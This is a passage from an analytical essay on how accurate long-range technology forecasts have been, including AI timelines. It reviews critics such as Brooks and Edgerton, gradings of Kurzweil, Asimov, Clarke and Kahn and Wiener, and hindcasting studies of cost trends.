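A reader can check a forecast for this fault by looking for a price, a buyer and what the buyer uses now. Kahn and Wiener listed the cheap, automated production of one-of-a-kind items among their "very likely" innovations. More than twenty years later, Woudhuysen noted in *Back to the future again* (1989) that fashionable design critics were still announcing it as the future.

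The fax machine eventually succeeded, so its early enthusiasts were wrong about the date rather than the product. That distinction doesn't help someone who invested too early, but it matters to someone who wants to know what 2050 will be like. Schnaars's result also doesn't justify predicting failure every time. If one exciting forecast in five comes true, doing so is right 80% of the time but misses every technology that succeeds, including any that change the world.

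METR's time horizon measures what AI models can do, so forecasting it doesn't require assumptions about price or demand. Schnaars's questions become relevant when somebody concludes that because a model can do a job, companies will soon use it for that job.

### Selling certainty

In *The Fortune Sellers* (1997), the business consultant William Sherden described forecasting as an industry and argued that people dislike uncertainty enough to keep buying forecasts, even when the forecasts turn out badly. Max Dublin argued in *Futurehype* (1989) that many predictions are disguised instructions, because people who hear that something is coming begin to prepare for it. A writer in *Partisan Review* (1977) had similarly observed that futurologists attached to business, government or the military intend their analyses to have practical consequences.

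The market for forecasts can reward bad ones. Clients may prefer a confident forecaster to one who admits how little she knows, and a forecaster can protect her reputation by leaving out anything that might prove her wrong. Whatley and Agar found a 2022 report from the Future Today Institute, a consultancy, that predicted synthetic biology would make ageing treatable but gave no date. When they asked for earlier reports, a spokesperson replied that the institute no longer kept them on its shelves.

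It helps to ask whether a forecast has a date, who paid for it, where the forecaster's old predictions can be found, and what happened when earlier dates passed. Elon Musk, for example, has moved his date for a Mars mission from 2022 to 2024, then to 2026 and 2028.

Many futurists reply that they don't make predictions. Jane McGonigal of the Institute for the Future tells people to look ten years ahead so that they realise how much could change, whether or not it does. Whatley and Agar accept that this is good preparation for neglected risks. But McGonigal herself cites research showing that people who imagine an event vividly come to think it more likely. A dated scenario such as *AI 2027* could have the same effect on its readers, even though it is accompanied by published probabilities that anyone can score.

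The charge is about motives, and a motive doesn't make a forecast false. Gordon Moore's forecast succeeded even though he was running research at a chip company when he made it. Whatley and Agar also ask why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, worries about a competitor if he truly expects AGI to make market capitalism obsolete. This argument is weak, because someone who expects AGI to be that powerful has good reason to want to build it first.

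### The old things people go on using

The historian David Edgerton traces bad forecasts to bad history. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he objects that histories of technology are mostly histories of invention, arranged by when things first appeared. A history of *use* looks very different. For example, the German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 had tanks and aircraft, but it also depended on hundreds of thousands of horses. Edgerton also thinks that people exaggerate a technology's importance when they don't compare it with the best available alternative.

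Old machines can stay in use long after new ones appear, contrary to what someone who has learned history as a list of inventions will expect. Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher and former director of MIT's computer science laboratory, has collected examples. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he reports that new factories still use a type of controller introduced in 1968, which engineers program as if it were a network of electromechanical relays. One large manufacturer of these controllers told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

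New technology can take years to replace existing equipment. Suppose cars last 16 years and there are equal numbers of each age. Even if every new car from tomorrow drove itself, half the cars on the road would still need a driver eight years later. A reader can therefore ask a forecaster how long the existing equipment lasts and whether she has confused the date of an invention with the date of its effects.

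Defenders reply that software can spread without waiting for old factories to wear out. A company can give a new AI model to millions of customers in a day if it has enough computers to run it. Edgerton's point also has little bearing on a forecast that one company will automate its own research, because that company needn't wait for others to adopt the technology. It is a much stronger objection to forecasts of transformative AI, which by definition must change the economy or society.

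### "Unstoppable"

In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams predicted that by 2025 at the latest, the pace of technological progress would resemble a straight line to infinity. He took the rate at which coal extraction doubled and applied the same law to human thought. Fisher and Severini treat him as a forerunner of today's transformationalists, who they think often attribute a purpose or destiny to technology. Altman has called the future "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sometimes attributes exponential growth to costs and incentives, but at other times seems to treat it as a property of technology itself.

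A forecaster who treats growth as a property of technology doesn't have to explain what keeps it going, so she can easily miss the point at which it will stop. She also stops noticing that companies choose what to build and governments choose what to permit, and a forecast that leaves these choices out makes them harder to question.

Fisher and Severini worry mainly about races to build AGI. If every company believes a rival will build AGI anyway, a company that holds back loses its lead without preventing AGI, so all of them hurry. They suggest that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

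A reader can detect the fault by checking whether a forecast states its conditions. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave dates that assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, so readers can see whose decisions could make those dates wrong. Readers can't learn this from Altman's "unstoppable".

Yet if a belief in inevitability does fuel a race, it makes early dates more likely to be right. Fisher and Severini's objection to this way of speaking is therefore mainly political, and only secondarily a reason to expect the forecasts to fail. A defender can also say that competition is a real cause. Although one company can stop by itself, stopping all of them requires an agreement that a forecaster may reasonably doubt they will reach.

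### Horizon bias

In *How to Think about Progress*, Agar, Whatley and Weijers (2024) use the term "horizon bias" for the belief that whatever people can imagine achieving with technology must be close. Their main example is cancer. By their account, researchers in the early 1970s were so confident in new chemotherapies that they expected to defeat the disease within five years.

Critics explain the bias partly by selective memory. People remember the Moon landing and the eradication of smallpox, and forget the promises that failed. Ignorance also contributes. In *The blind spot that Silicon Valley hype-artists love to exploit*, Agar and Whatley point out that the less someone knows about biology, the more seems possible in it. Experts are vulnerable too, because when they can list the steps to a goal, they may think they have foreseen all of them.

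A list of steps misleads when it gives only the most likely time for each one. For example, a hypothetical project has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of taking one year and a 20% chance of taking six. Adding up the most likely times gives five years, but the project has only about a 33% chance of finishing that quickly, and it takes ten years on average.

A reader can check a forecast for horizon bias by asking which of its steps anybody has done before. Phrases such as "for all we know" and "all we would need to do is" often hide steps that nobody understands.

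The evidence for horizon bias is mostly anecdotal, and Agar and colleagues chose the anecdotes. Some technologies have arrived early, including the COVID-19 vaccines, which they mention. Horizon bias should also lead forecasters to predict AI progress too early, but Todd found the opposite. Agar and Whatley accept that a solution to cancer or climate change could come tomorrow, but they argue that it is irrational to expect this. They compare the optimist to someone who buys a lottery ticket and immediately bids on a mansion.

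### Brooks's seven errors

Brooks's essay is the best-known list of criticisms of AI forecasts. Other critics make some of the same criticisms of futurism generally.

| Error | What goes wrong | Brooks's example |
|---|---|---|
| Over- and underestimating | People expect too much of a technology at first and too little later | The American military nearly cancelled GPS several times; now power grids depend on it |
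| Imagining magic | Nobody knows the limits of a machine that doesn't exist, so people assume it has none | Isaac Newton, shown an iPhone, might expect it to turn lead into gold |
| Performance versus competence | People assume that a machine with one skill has the related skills a person would have | A program that labels a photo "people playing Frisbee" can't say whether a Frisbee is edible |
| Suitcase words | One word covers many different abilities | "Learning" to use chopsticks and "learning" a tune |
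| Exponentials | People extend growth beyond whatever was causing it | The memory of the iPod |
| Hollywood scenarios | One new machine appears in an otherwise unchanged world | A film robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper |
| Speed of deployment | People forget that equipment is expensive and lasts for decades | The B-52H bomber, last built in 1962 and still flying |

Brooks made this mistake himself with the iPod. He used to show research sponsors how the memory in a $400 iPod had doubled repeatedly, from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. Extending that trend to 2017 gives 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone that year had 256. The doubling stopped because people already had room for their music, photos and videos, although engineers could still make larger memories.

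The "magic" charge applies to anyone who answers every doubt about AGI by saying it will be too powerful for the doubt to matter, because no observation could refute that answer. But believers in powerful AI don't have to argue this way. In an essay quoted by Brothers Judd, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, concedes that even a "country of geniuses" would be limited by the need to build hardware and conduct experiments. He concludes that progress would be much faster but not instantaneous, which is a claim critics can dispute.

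Brooks also thinks superintelligent machines can't take the world by surprise, because people will have lived with less capable ones for years. His argument depends on people having time to adjust to each stage, and they may have little if AI speeds up its own development as much as the AI Futures Project expects.

Some of Brooks's own claims look weaker now than when he made them. Brooks (2017) wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. METR has since found that some models can complete software tasks that take professionals hours. Brooks distinguishes performance from competence, so he could reply that completing a task doesn't show understanding. But if no performance would count as evidence of understanding, his claim is as hard to refute as the claims about magical future technology that he criticises.

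His claims about physical work and slow deployment seem better supported. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him denying that the world was about to replace human drivers or eliminate coding as a job. Unlike most critics of futurism, he also publishes dated predictions and scores them every year.

### Failures of nerve

Brooks admitted that he should be wary of the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke collected confident claims that something was impossible and divided them into two groups. In a *failure of imagination*, the forecaster is wrong because nobody has yet discovered some crucial fact, as happened to Rutherford. In a *failure of nerve*, the forecaster has all the facts she needs but won't accept what they imply.

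One of Clarke's examples was A. W. Bickerton, a chemistry professor who argued in 1926 that nobody could shoot anything to the Moon. He calculated that lifting a gram of matter out of the Earth's gravity takes about 15,000 calories, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500, so the explosive couldn't even lift itself. Both figures were about right. But Bickerton could have seen, without any new discovery, that a rocket burns most of its fuel near the ground and leaves the exhaust behind, so a large amount of fuel can send a small load to the Moon.

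Each side can therefore produce a list. *The Perils of Prediction* begins with overcautious experts and then argues that overpredictions are the larger and more influential category. Neither list shows how often such errors happen, because its compiler knew the outcomes when choosing the examples. (Some examples may not even be real. The Western Union memo of 1876 that dismissed the telephone, which the chapter includes, is probably apocryphal.)

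A fault found in most failed forecasts may not help predict failure, because it may be just as common in successful ones. For example, a critic might study 100 forecasts and find that 75 failed and that enthusiasts wrote 60 of those. If enthusiasts also wrote 20 of the 25 successes, they were right in 20 cases out of 80 and everyone else in 5 out of 20, which is 25% for both. To show that enthusiasm does harm, the critic has to count the successes as well as the failures, in a set of forecasts that she chose without looking at the results.

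Most of the critics in this tradition haven't done that. Berenson and Schnaars came closer by reviewing a sample, but a low success rate doesn't by itself show that infatuation with technology caused the failures. *Toward the Year 2018*, a book of predictions from 1968, shows how much a critic's verdict can depend on which predictions are selected. ArtsJournal's *How Futurists In 1968 Envisioned 2018* found an unnervingly accurate prediction in it for every amusingly wrong one, so a writer could use the same fourteen essays to mock the book or to praise it.

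Even a single prediction can be hard to score. Time reported that the Year 2000 forecasters had predicted an American national product of $3.6 trillion, about $5 trillion below the actual figure. But prices roughly quadrupled between the mid-1960s and the late 1990s. If the forecasters meant the dollars of their day, as economists usually do in such projections, the actual figure was only a little over $2 trillion and their forecast was much too high.

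## What graded long-range forecasts show

Schnaars and Berenson found that fewer than one in four forecasts came true. Such a figure depends heavily on which forecasts the grader picks and how strictly she marks them. For example, Ray Kurzweil puts his own accuracy at 86%, while Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, puts it at 7%. Two panels of volunteers arrived at 42% and 30%.

### Four grades for Kurzweil

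The 86% refers to 147 predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis reported that 115 of them had come true and that another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two out. Without those 12, the figure is 78%. Diamandis pointed his readers to a list of predictions on Wikipedia, and Luu marked that list as it had stood when the article appeared. (The record has commercial value. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, the Singularity University, which the two men founded, charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course.)

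Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) took 172 statements about 2009 from a single book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Nine volunteers rated statements on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false, with 3 for "cannot decide". Of their ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". Another group of volunteers, from a website called Youtopia, used the same scale and was harsher, with 30% and 57%.

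Some disagreement between graders starts before they judge any claims, when they divide the prose into separate claims. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about local roads true. Splitting the sentence this way gives Kurzweil one out of two, whereas he may get zero if it is graded as a single claim.

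Splitting predictions into separate statements also multiplies mistakes that have a common cause. When Armstrong later tested Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, his volunteers unanimously marked five statements false. All five were about virtual reality, so one wrong idea counted as five mistakes. A forecaster who is right about the price of chips can likewise earn several marks by applying that idea to laptops, phones and supercomputers.

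Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to grade. Luu didn't score statements that something "may" happen, because they are true whether or not it does. That is probably the only workable rule for a book without probabilities, but Luu also criticises futurists for being too certain, and his rule excludes the sentences in which they expressed doubt. Stating probabilities would have solved the problem. If a futurist gives each of fifty inventions a 30% chance, a grader can check whether about fifteen of them arrive.

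Graders can disagree about predictions that come true late. In a comment on Armstrong's results, a reader defending Kurzweil said that Kurzweil had expected solar power to reach its tipping point around 2010, and that Spain got there in 2012. A strict grader would mark this prediction false, while a lenient one would mark it nearly true. The lenient grader has a point, but Kurzweil has postponed some predictions as fast as their dates approached. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 his date was 2029, so he had postponed the prediction by 18 years in the space of 15.

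A prediction can also come true for a reason unrelated to the forecaster's argument. Kurzweil expected most teaching to be remote by 2019. He was wrong that year, but the COVID-19 pandemic made most teaching remote for part of 2020.

The grader also needs a baseline. Armstrong thought that a score of 30% was far better than chance, since these weren't yes-or-no questions, but there is no obvious way to calculate what chance would be. The best-rated of the 2019 statements was that a human underclass would still be an issue, which few people would have bet against. The useful comparison is with what other informed people expected in 1999. One reader remembered marking the predictions that seemed right in the margins of the book as a high-school student. A few hundred copies marked like that would be more useful than another panel of graders.

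### Mean, median and mode

Armstrong divided Kurzweil's text into 105 statements for the 2019 exercise. According to the call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), each volunteer would receive the statements in random order and rate them on the same five-point scale. Thirty-four people returned 3,078 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the shares as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% cannot decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

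The 12% is a share of ratings, so it doesn't mean that 12% of the statements, or about 13 of them, came true. Counting true statements requires combining about thirty ratings of each one into a single verdict, and there are several ways to do that. Suppose seven people rate a statement 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5. The most common rating (the mode) is 1, or true. The middle rating (the median) is 2, or weakly true. The mean is about 2.6, which is closer to "cannot decide" than to weakly true.

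A statement about cochlear implants split the panel this way. "True" was the most common rating, but so many people chose 4 or 5 that the mean was about 2.5. The panel may have disagreed about what counts as "widely used". The table comes from a recount that leaves out nine volunteers with large gaps in their answers.

| Rule for calling a statement true | Statements out of 105 | Share |
|---|---|---|
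| Mean below 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
| Median of 1 | 6 | 6% |
| Mean below 2 | 8 | 8% |
| Mode of 1 | 14 | 13% |

The count more than quadruples from the top row to the bottom, although the individual ratings are the same throughout. Requiring a mean below 1.5 is very strict, because a few people who misread a statement can push its mean above the cutoff. Using the mode is too lenient, because a statement can count as true even when most of the panel thought otherwise.

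Luu rounds each mean to the nearest rating, which gives three true statements and 32 false ones, and he dismisses the pooled 12% as nonsensical. The pooled figure is more meaningful than he allows. Because 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every statement, it is close to the score a typical volunteer would give Kurzweil, though it isn't the share of predictions that the panel agreed had come true.

The predictions for 2019 score poorly under all of these rules. False and weakly false ratings outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one, whereas Armstrong's volunteers had split nearly evenly between true and false ratings for the 2009 predictions. The volunteers and the statements were different, but a gap this large suggests that Kurzweil did much worse at twenty years than at ten.

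### Big ideas and domain knowledge

Luu graded Kurzweil as part of a larger study of which prediction methods work. To avoid choosing futurists for their successes or failures, he used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. None of them did well. He then added some people he remembered as accurate.

| Forecaster | On Wikipedia's list? | Luu's score | What the forecaster relied on, according to Luu |
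|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Yes | 7% | Exponential growth in almost everything |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Yes | 3% | Quantum physics, computers and biotechnology |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | Yes | 10% | Extending existing trends |
| Alvin Toffler | Yes | Too vague to score | Accelerating change |
| Gerard O'Neill, physicist | Yes | About 0%, from few predictions | Doing the opposite of earlier futurists |
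| Steve Yegge, programmer | No | 50% | Knowledge of the software industry |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | No | 100% (23 bets) | Taking the safe side of other people's rash bets |

Luu concludes that the poor predictors applied one or two big ideas to every subject without knowing much about any of them. In 1998, Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and expected homes to have a huge number of them by 2005. O'Neill expected many space colonies by about 2010. Kurzweil fitted a curve to the shrinking of transistors and projected that computing would speed up at an increasing rate. Semiconductor engineers at the time expected shrinking transistors to soon stop bringing the usual performance gains, and Luu recalls that even undergraduates learned this in class.

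The accurate predictors knew their subject in detail and were hard on their own mistakes. Yegge, for example, thought readers discussing Luu's grading of him had been too generous to him. Luu also praises memos from the 1990s in which Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. He couldn't score these predictions in the same way because they had no clear dates.

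This agrees with Norton's requirement that a forecaster know what is driving a trend. But the comparison is weak evidence for it, because Luu acknowledges that he chose the good predictors after he knew they were good. Most of Yegge's predictions were about the next five to ten years in his own industry. Caplan waits for somebody to say something rash and bets against it, which works well for winning bets but doesn't help him foresee a large change. He was also lucky at least once. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020.

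Inside knowledge does not guarantee accuracy either. Luu himself cites Steve Ballmer, who was running Microsoft, with information as good as his predecessors had, when he said that the iPhone had no chance of significant market share. The study's negative result, that neither fame as a futurist nor Kaku's claim to have interviewed more than 150 scientists was a sign of accuracy, is stronger than its positive one.

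### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky reached a more favourable verdict from a different sample in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb Research to grade predictions by the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb excluded their fiction and searched 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, for predictions about technology and its effects.

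Graders marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). Karnofsky's totals cover predictions at least 30 years ahead, and his percentages leave out the ambiguous cases. The last column of the table counts those cases as misses.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct | Share correct at difficulty 4–5 | Share correct if ambiguous cases are misses |
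|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. He also expected that by then people would read documents and passages from books on their phone screens, and that vehicles would hover a foot or two off the ground. In the same year, Clarke foresaw that satellites would let someone do business from Bali as easily as from London. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe ones, such as that there would be no time travel.

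Karnofsky calls this record "fine". He finds Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad, and thinks that together they were mediocre but far from clueless. He argues that people who spend thousands of hours on a forecast and state probabilities should do better than writers guessing in passing, and that even Asimov's hit rate would be enough to justify taking forecasts of transformative AI seriously.

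Arb's method was generous to predictions with no clear date, which were the majority. Arb gave them the average lead time of the same author's dated predictions, but it is easier to be right that something will happen eventually than that it will happen by 2014. Only 18 difficult predictions about technology had a definite date and a clear outcome, and 11 of those were correct. That is a good score, but six more failures would have made it a bad one. The choice of authors may matter too. A commenter, chris lons, suggests that only reasonably good forecasters could have become the Big Three, because fiction that the future makes ridiculous doesn't last, though Heinlein's results are some evidence against this.

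The grading is only moderately repeatable. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer had a language model extract predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles and score them on Arb's scale. Ten of the extracted predictions matched Arb's, and seven of those got the same score. Spicer had already adjusted his instructions to bring the model's results closer to Arb's, so an independent grader might have agreed less often.

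### Why Luu and Karnofsky disagree

*Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents Luu's essay as a case against Karnofsky and Arb, and against basing plans for the far future on long-range forecasts. Luu mainly objects that Karnofsky, in summarising Kurzweil's record, counts predictions rated "weakly true" as true. Luu argues that a prediction that is less than true as written is false.

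A critic replied that Luu's grading treats very different misses alike. Predicting in 1960 that something would happen in 2010, when it happened in 2011, is a different kind of error from predicting for 1965 something that still hasn't happened. How much a miss matters depends on what the reader wants the forecast for, as it did with the early forecasts of the fax machine.

Strictness about near misses can't explain most of the gap. Counting every ambiguous case as a failure lowers Asimov's score from 44% to 35% and Clarke's from 47% to 40%, but Luu's futurists score 10% or below. Luu's futurists seem to have made a different kind of prediction. Kurzweil and O'Neill described a world transformed in many ways at once by a particular date, whereas many of Clarke's correct predictions, in Karnofsky's opinion, were that progress would *not* be very exciting. Arb's undated predictions probably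 account for some of the rest of the gap.

Much of the disagreement is about what to conclude from the hit rates. Luu asks whether someone should believe what a futurist says, and for anyone on either list the answer is "usually not". Karnofsky asks whether people can make non-obvious predictions, decades ahead, that have a reasonable chance of coming true, and Asimov's record suggests that some can. A 45% hit rate is quite good for forecasts offered tentatively but poor for forecasts stated with certainty. These rates don't show how likely a particular forecast about AI is to come true, because it may resemble Clarke's cautious remarks about rockets or Heinlein's predictions, of which one in 17 succeeded.

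### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for better evidence among professional forecasting exercises. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reports that he learned little, mostly because of how people had made the forecasts:

- Many are too vague to mark. A forecast from 1964 promised "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable one is.
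- Others are precise, but the data to check them are missing or contradictory.
- Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and few studies allow a comparison with a simple rival method.
- Hardly anyone had planned to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.
- Even where one method did better, the design seldom shows that the method was the cause.

He adds that old forecasting exercises may differ from the forecasts a grant-maker needs today. The National Research Council argues that a forecast needn't be accurate to be successful, because nobody can know its accuracy in advance. That argument may justify forecasting meant to prepare people for surprises, but it isn't a reason to believe the predicted dates.

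Grading forecasts only as right or wrong also discards information about how far off they were. One of Muehlhauser's examples, from 1972, predicted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level that year was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. Another, from 1967, predicted that installed power in the European Economic Community (presumably nuclear power) would grow a hundredfold between 1970 and 2000, to 370,000 megawatts. The actual figure was far lower. Both forecasts were wrong, but the first was close enough to be useful for planning.

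*The Year 2000*, by Kahn and Wiener, is the best-known professional forecast to have been graded in full. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate the book's hundred "very likely" innovations from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" About 45 had an average rating of 2 or better, which he counted as accurate. The best-rated included satellite broadcasts to the home and the pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

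Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, asks how confident Kahn and Wiener were in their list of 100 innovations. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each one, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Even if they meant only that 90–95 of them each had, say, a 65–90% chance, they should have expected roughly 60 to 85 successes. But they also published a separate list of "less likely" innovations, with odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%. That suggests they gave each innovation on the main list more than an 83% chance, and Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

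The Brier score shows how costly this was. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. If Kahn and Wiener gave each item 90% and 45% came true, their score was

$$0.45\times(1-0.9)^2+0.55\times(0-0.9)^2=0.45.$$

Someone who answered "50%" to every item would have scored 0.25. Kahn and Wiener would therefore have done much better by giving that answer throughout, even though 45 of the innovations on their list arrived on time. Karnofsky similarly says that past forecasters were overconfident but could still make interesting predictions with a decent chance of coming true.

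Accuracy also varied widely between fields. Albright sorted the hundred forecasts into nine groups, such as health, defence and aerospace. The forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, and every other group did worse. Computing forecasts probably benefited from a steady, measurable trend, which a topic such as human hibernation lacked. A forecaster in 1967 who knew that components were getting cheaper every year could infer that businesses would use more computers.

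### Studies of many forecasters

Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, led a broader study for the American Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarises her report of August 2012. Forecasts that extended quantitative trends did better on timing than those based on opinion. The report also warned against forecasts without dates or measurable events.

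*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) is a journal article that Mullins co-wrote. It agrees with Mullins's account because both describe the same research. Of nine attributes that might affect accuracy, only the method and the lead time made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, and the authors couldn't explain why from their data.

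The study's most quoted result is that long-term forecasts did worse than a random guess. This depends on how a random guess is defined, and Muehlhauser isn't convinced by the study's definition. Suppose an invention arrives in 2000 and a grader accepts any date within five years of that. Someone in 1980 who picks a year at random from the next forty has about a 28% chance of being right, but only an 11% chance if she picks from the next hundred. A forecaster who is right 20% of the time does worse than the first guess and better than the second. The result is good evidence that the long-term forecasts were poor, but much weaker evidence that people would have done better by guessing at random.

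Muehlhauser paid the same researchers for a follow-up on long-range forecasts, which Mullins completed in 2018. She registered the plan in advance, which guards against choosing the analysis after seeing the results, and published every forecast with its grade. Muehlhauser still found the results hard to learn from, because the old forecasts were unclear and lacked a convincing baseline, and careful analysis couldn't fix either problem.

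In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti graded forecasts from the 1990s about military technology around 2020 and judged their overall accuracy to be quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did better than forecasts about technologies with physical effects. These results may not conflict with the finding by Fye and colleagues that long-term forecasts do worse than guessing, because Kott and Perconti studied specialists writing about one field over one period, while Fye and colleagues mixed many fields and sources. Armies also pay to develop the weapons they expect to need, so some of the military forecasts may have been closer to plans.

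Karnofsky mentions overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37% from two other papers in Muehlhauser's survey, but says he can't interpret either without knowing how hard the predictions were. The same caution applies to every hit rate in this literature.

The studies also differ on the direction of error. *Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post based on its author's reading of old predictions, describes futurists as better than respectable opinion at judging what would be feasible, but often too optimistic about timing. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to name a date too late as too early. Famous futurists may be more optimistic than the people who write technology forecasts for governments and companies. The measurement may also be biased, because nobody can calculate how many years early a forecast was until the event happens, so a tally limited to events that have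 happened omits the most over-optimistic forecasts.

Only one of these studies tests stated probabilities over decades. In 2023 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about world politics 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions had fixed answers, so graders did not have to judge partial hits. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on the topics where specialists had no advantage.

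So Luu's faith in domain knowledge is justified for only some subjects, even within politics. Acquiring a nuclear weapon takes a small number of governments years of visible work, which specialists can follow. They have less to follow when a border changes because a state collapses. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, so success at predicting them doesn't prove that anyone can give good 25-year probabilities for new technology.

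### Which forecasts the record condemns

Long-range forecasting fails most clearly when forecasters answer every question with one big idea, usually exponential growth, and never count their misses. Kurzweil, Toffler and O'Neill all did badly with this approach, and no grader who marked their predictions as written found otherwise. Unqualified confidence at long range does no better, since even Kahn and Wiener's relatively good list was a disaster at 90% confidence. Extending a measured trend is among the better methods for predicting timing, as Mullins found, provided that the forecaster sticks to the quantity measured.

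Forecasts have done worst on large physical projects, such as space colonies, and on detailed pictures of how people will live. Forecasts about computing and information did best in three separate sets of forecasts, those of Albright, of Fye and colleagues, and of Kott and Perconti. This is some reason to trust AI forecasts, but a weaker one than it appears. Most of those forecasts came from decades when chips improved steadily, and they concerned what computers would do for people rather than machines that could replace them. Kurzweil also made errors about computing in his forecasts for 2019. He expected carbon nanotubes to have replaced silicon, which meant predicting a specific discovery and not just a level of performance.

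Nearly all the evidence concerns forecasts made ten to fifty years ahead, and none of it supports trusting a single confident date at that distance. Still, hit rates of 30–50% on non-obvious claims are too high for such forecasts to be worthless, unless the graders were very lenient. The record is not yet enough to show whether people can give well-calibrated probabilities for new technology decades ahead. Hardly anyone tried before the 1990s, so almost no earlier forecasts of the form "40% by 2050" have been graded.

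## How forecast error grows with lead time

If a technology has a long series of measurements, researchers can use hindcasting to find out how wide a margin of error a careful forecaster should allow at ten or twenty years. They choose a past date, make a forecast from the data available by then, and compare it with what happened next. A single series can supply dozens of forecasts that can be checked immediately because the outcomes are already known. Old forecasts without probabilities can't show how wide the margin should be.

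### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. Each series covered between 10 and 39 years and gave the cost of one unit after inflation. They compared six forecasting rules, of which two are well known:

- Moore's law, in its general form, says that cost falls by a constant percentage every year.
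- Wright's law, which goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, says that cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production is everything the industry has made so far.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did almost as well. Nagy and colleagues dropped a rule combining the two from the comparison because its predictions were so erratic, although it fitted past data well. For the remaining rules, the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 for each year of lead time. Using data up to 2009, the team forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

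Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. Beer, sodium, sugar and aluminium, whose costs change slowly, were among the easiest to forecast.

Moore's and Wright's laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls as $C=C_0e^{-\mu t}$ and cumulative production grows as $Q=Q_0e^{rt}$, eliminating $t$ gives

$$C\propto Q^{-\mu/r},$$

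which is Wright's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate that $\mu$ is 0.121 and $r$ is 0.318 for solar modules. The exponent is therefore about 0.38, and each doubling of production goes with a 23% fall in cost. When they hindcast 51 technologies, they let Wright's law use each industry's actual future production, which no real forecaster would know. Even with this advantage, it did only slightly better than Moore's law.

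The two laws still have different implications for policy. If production brings costs down, a government can speed up the decline by subsidising production. If costs fall with time regardless, a subsidy only buys panels earlier, while they are still expensive. Hindcasts can't show which law is right while production grows so smoothly over time.

### A random walk with drift

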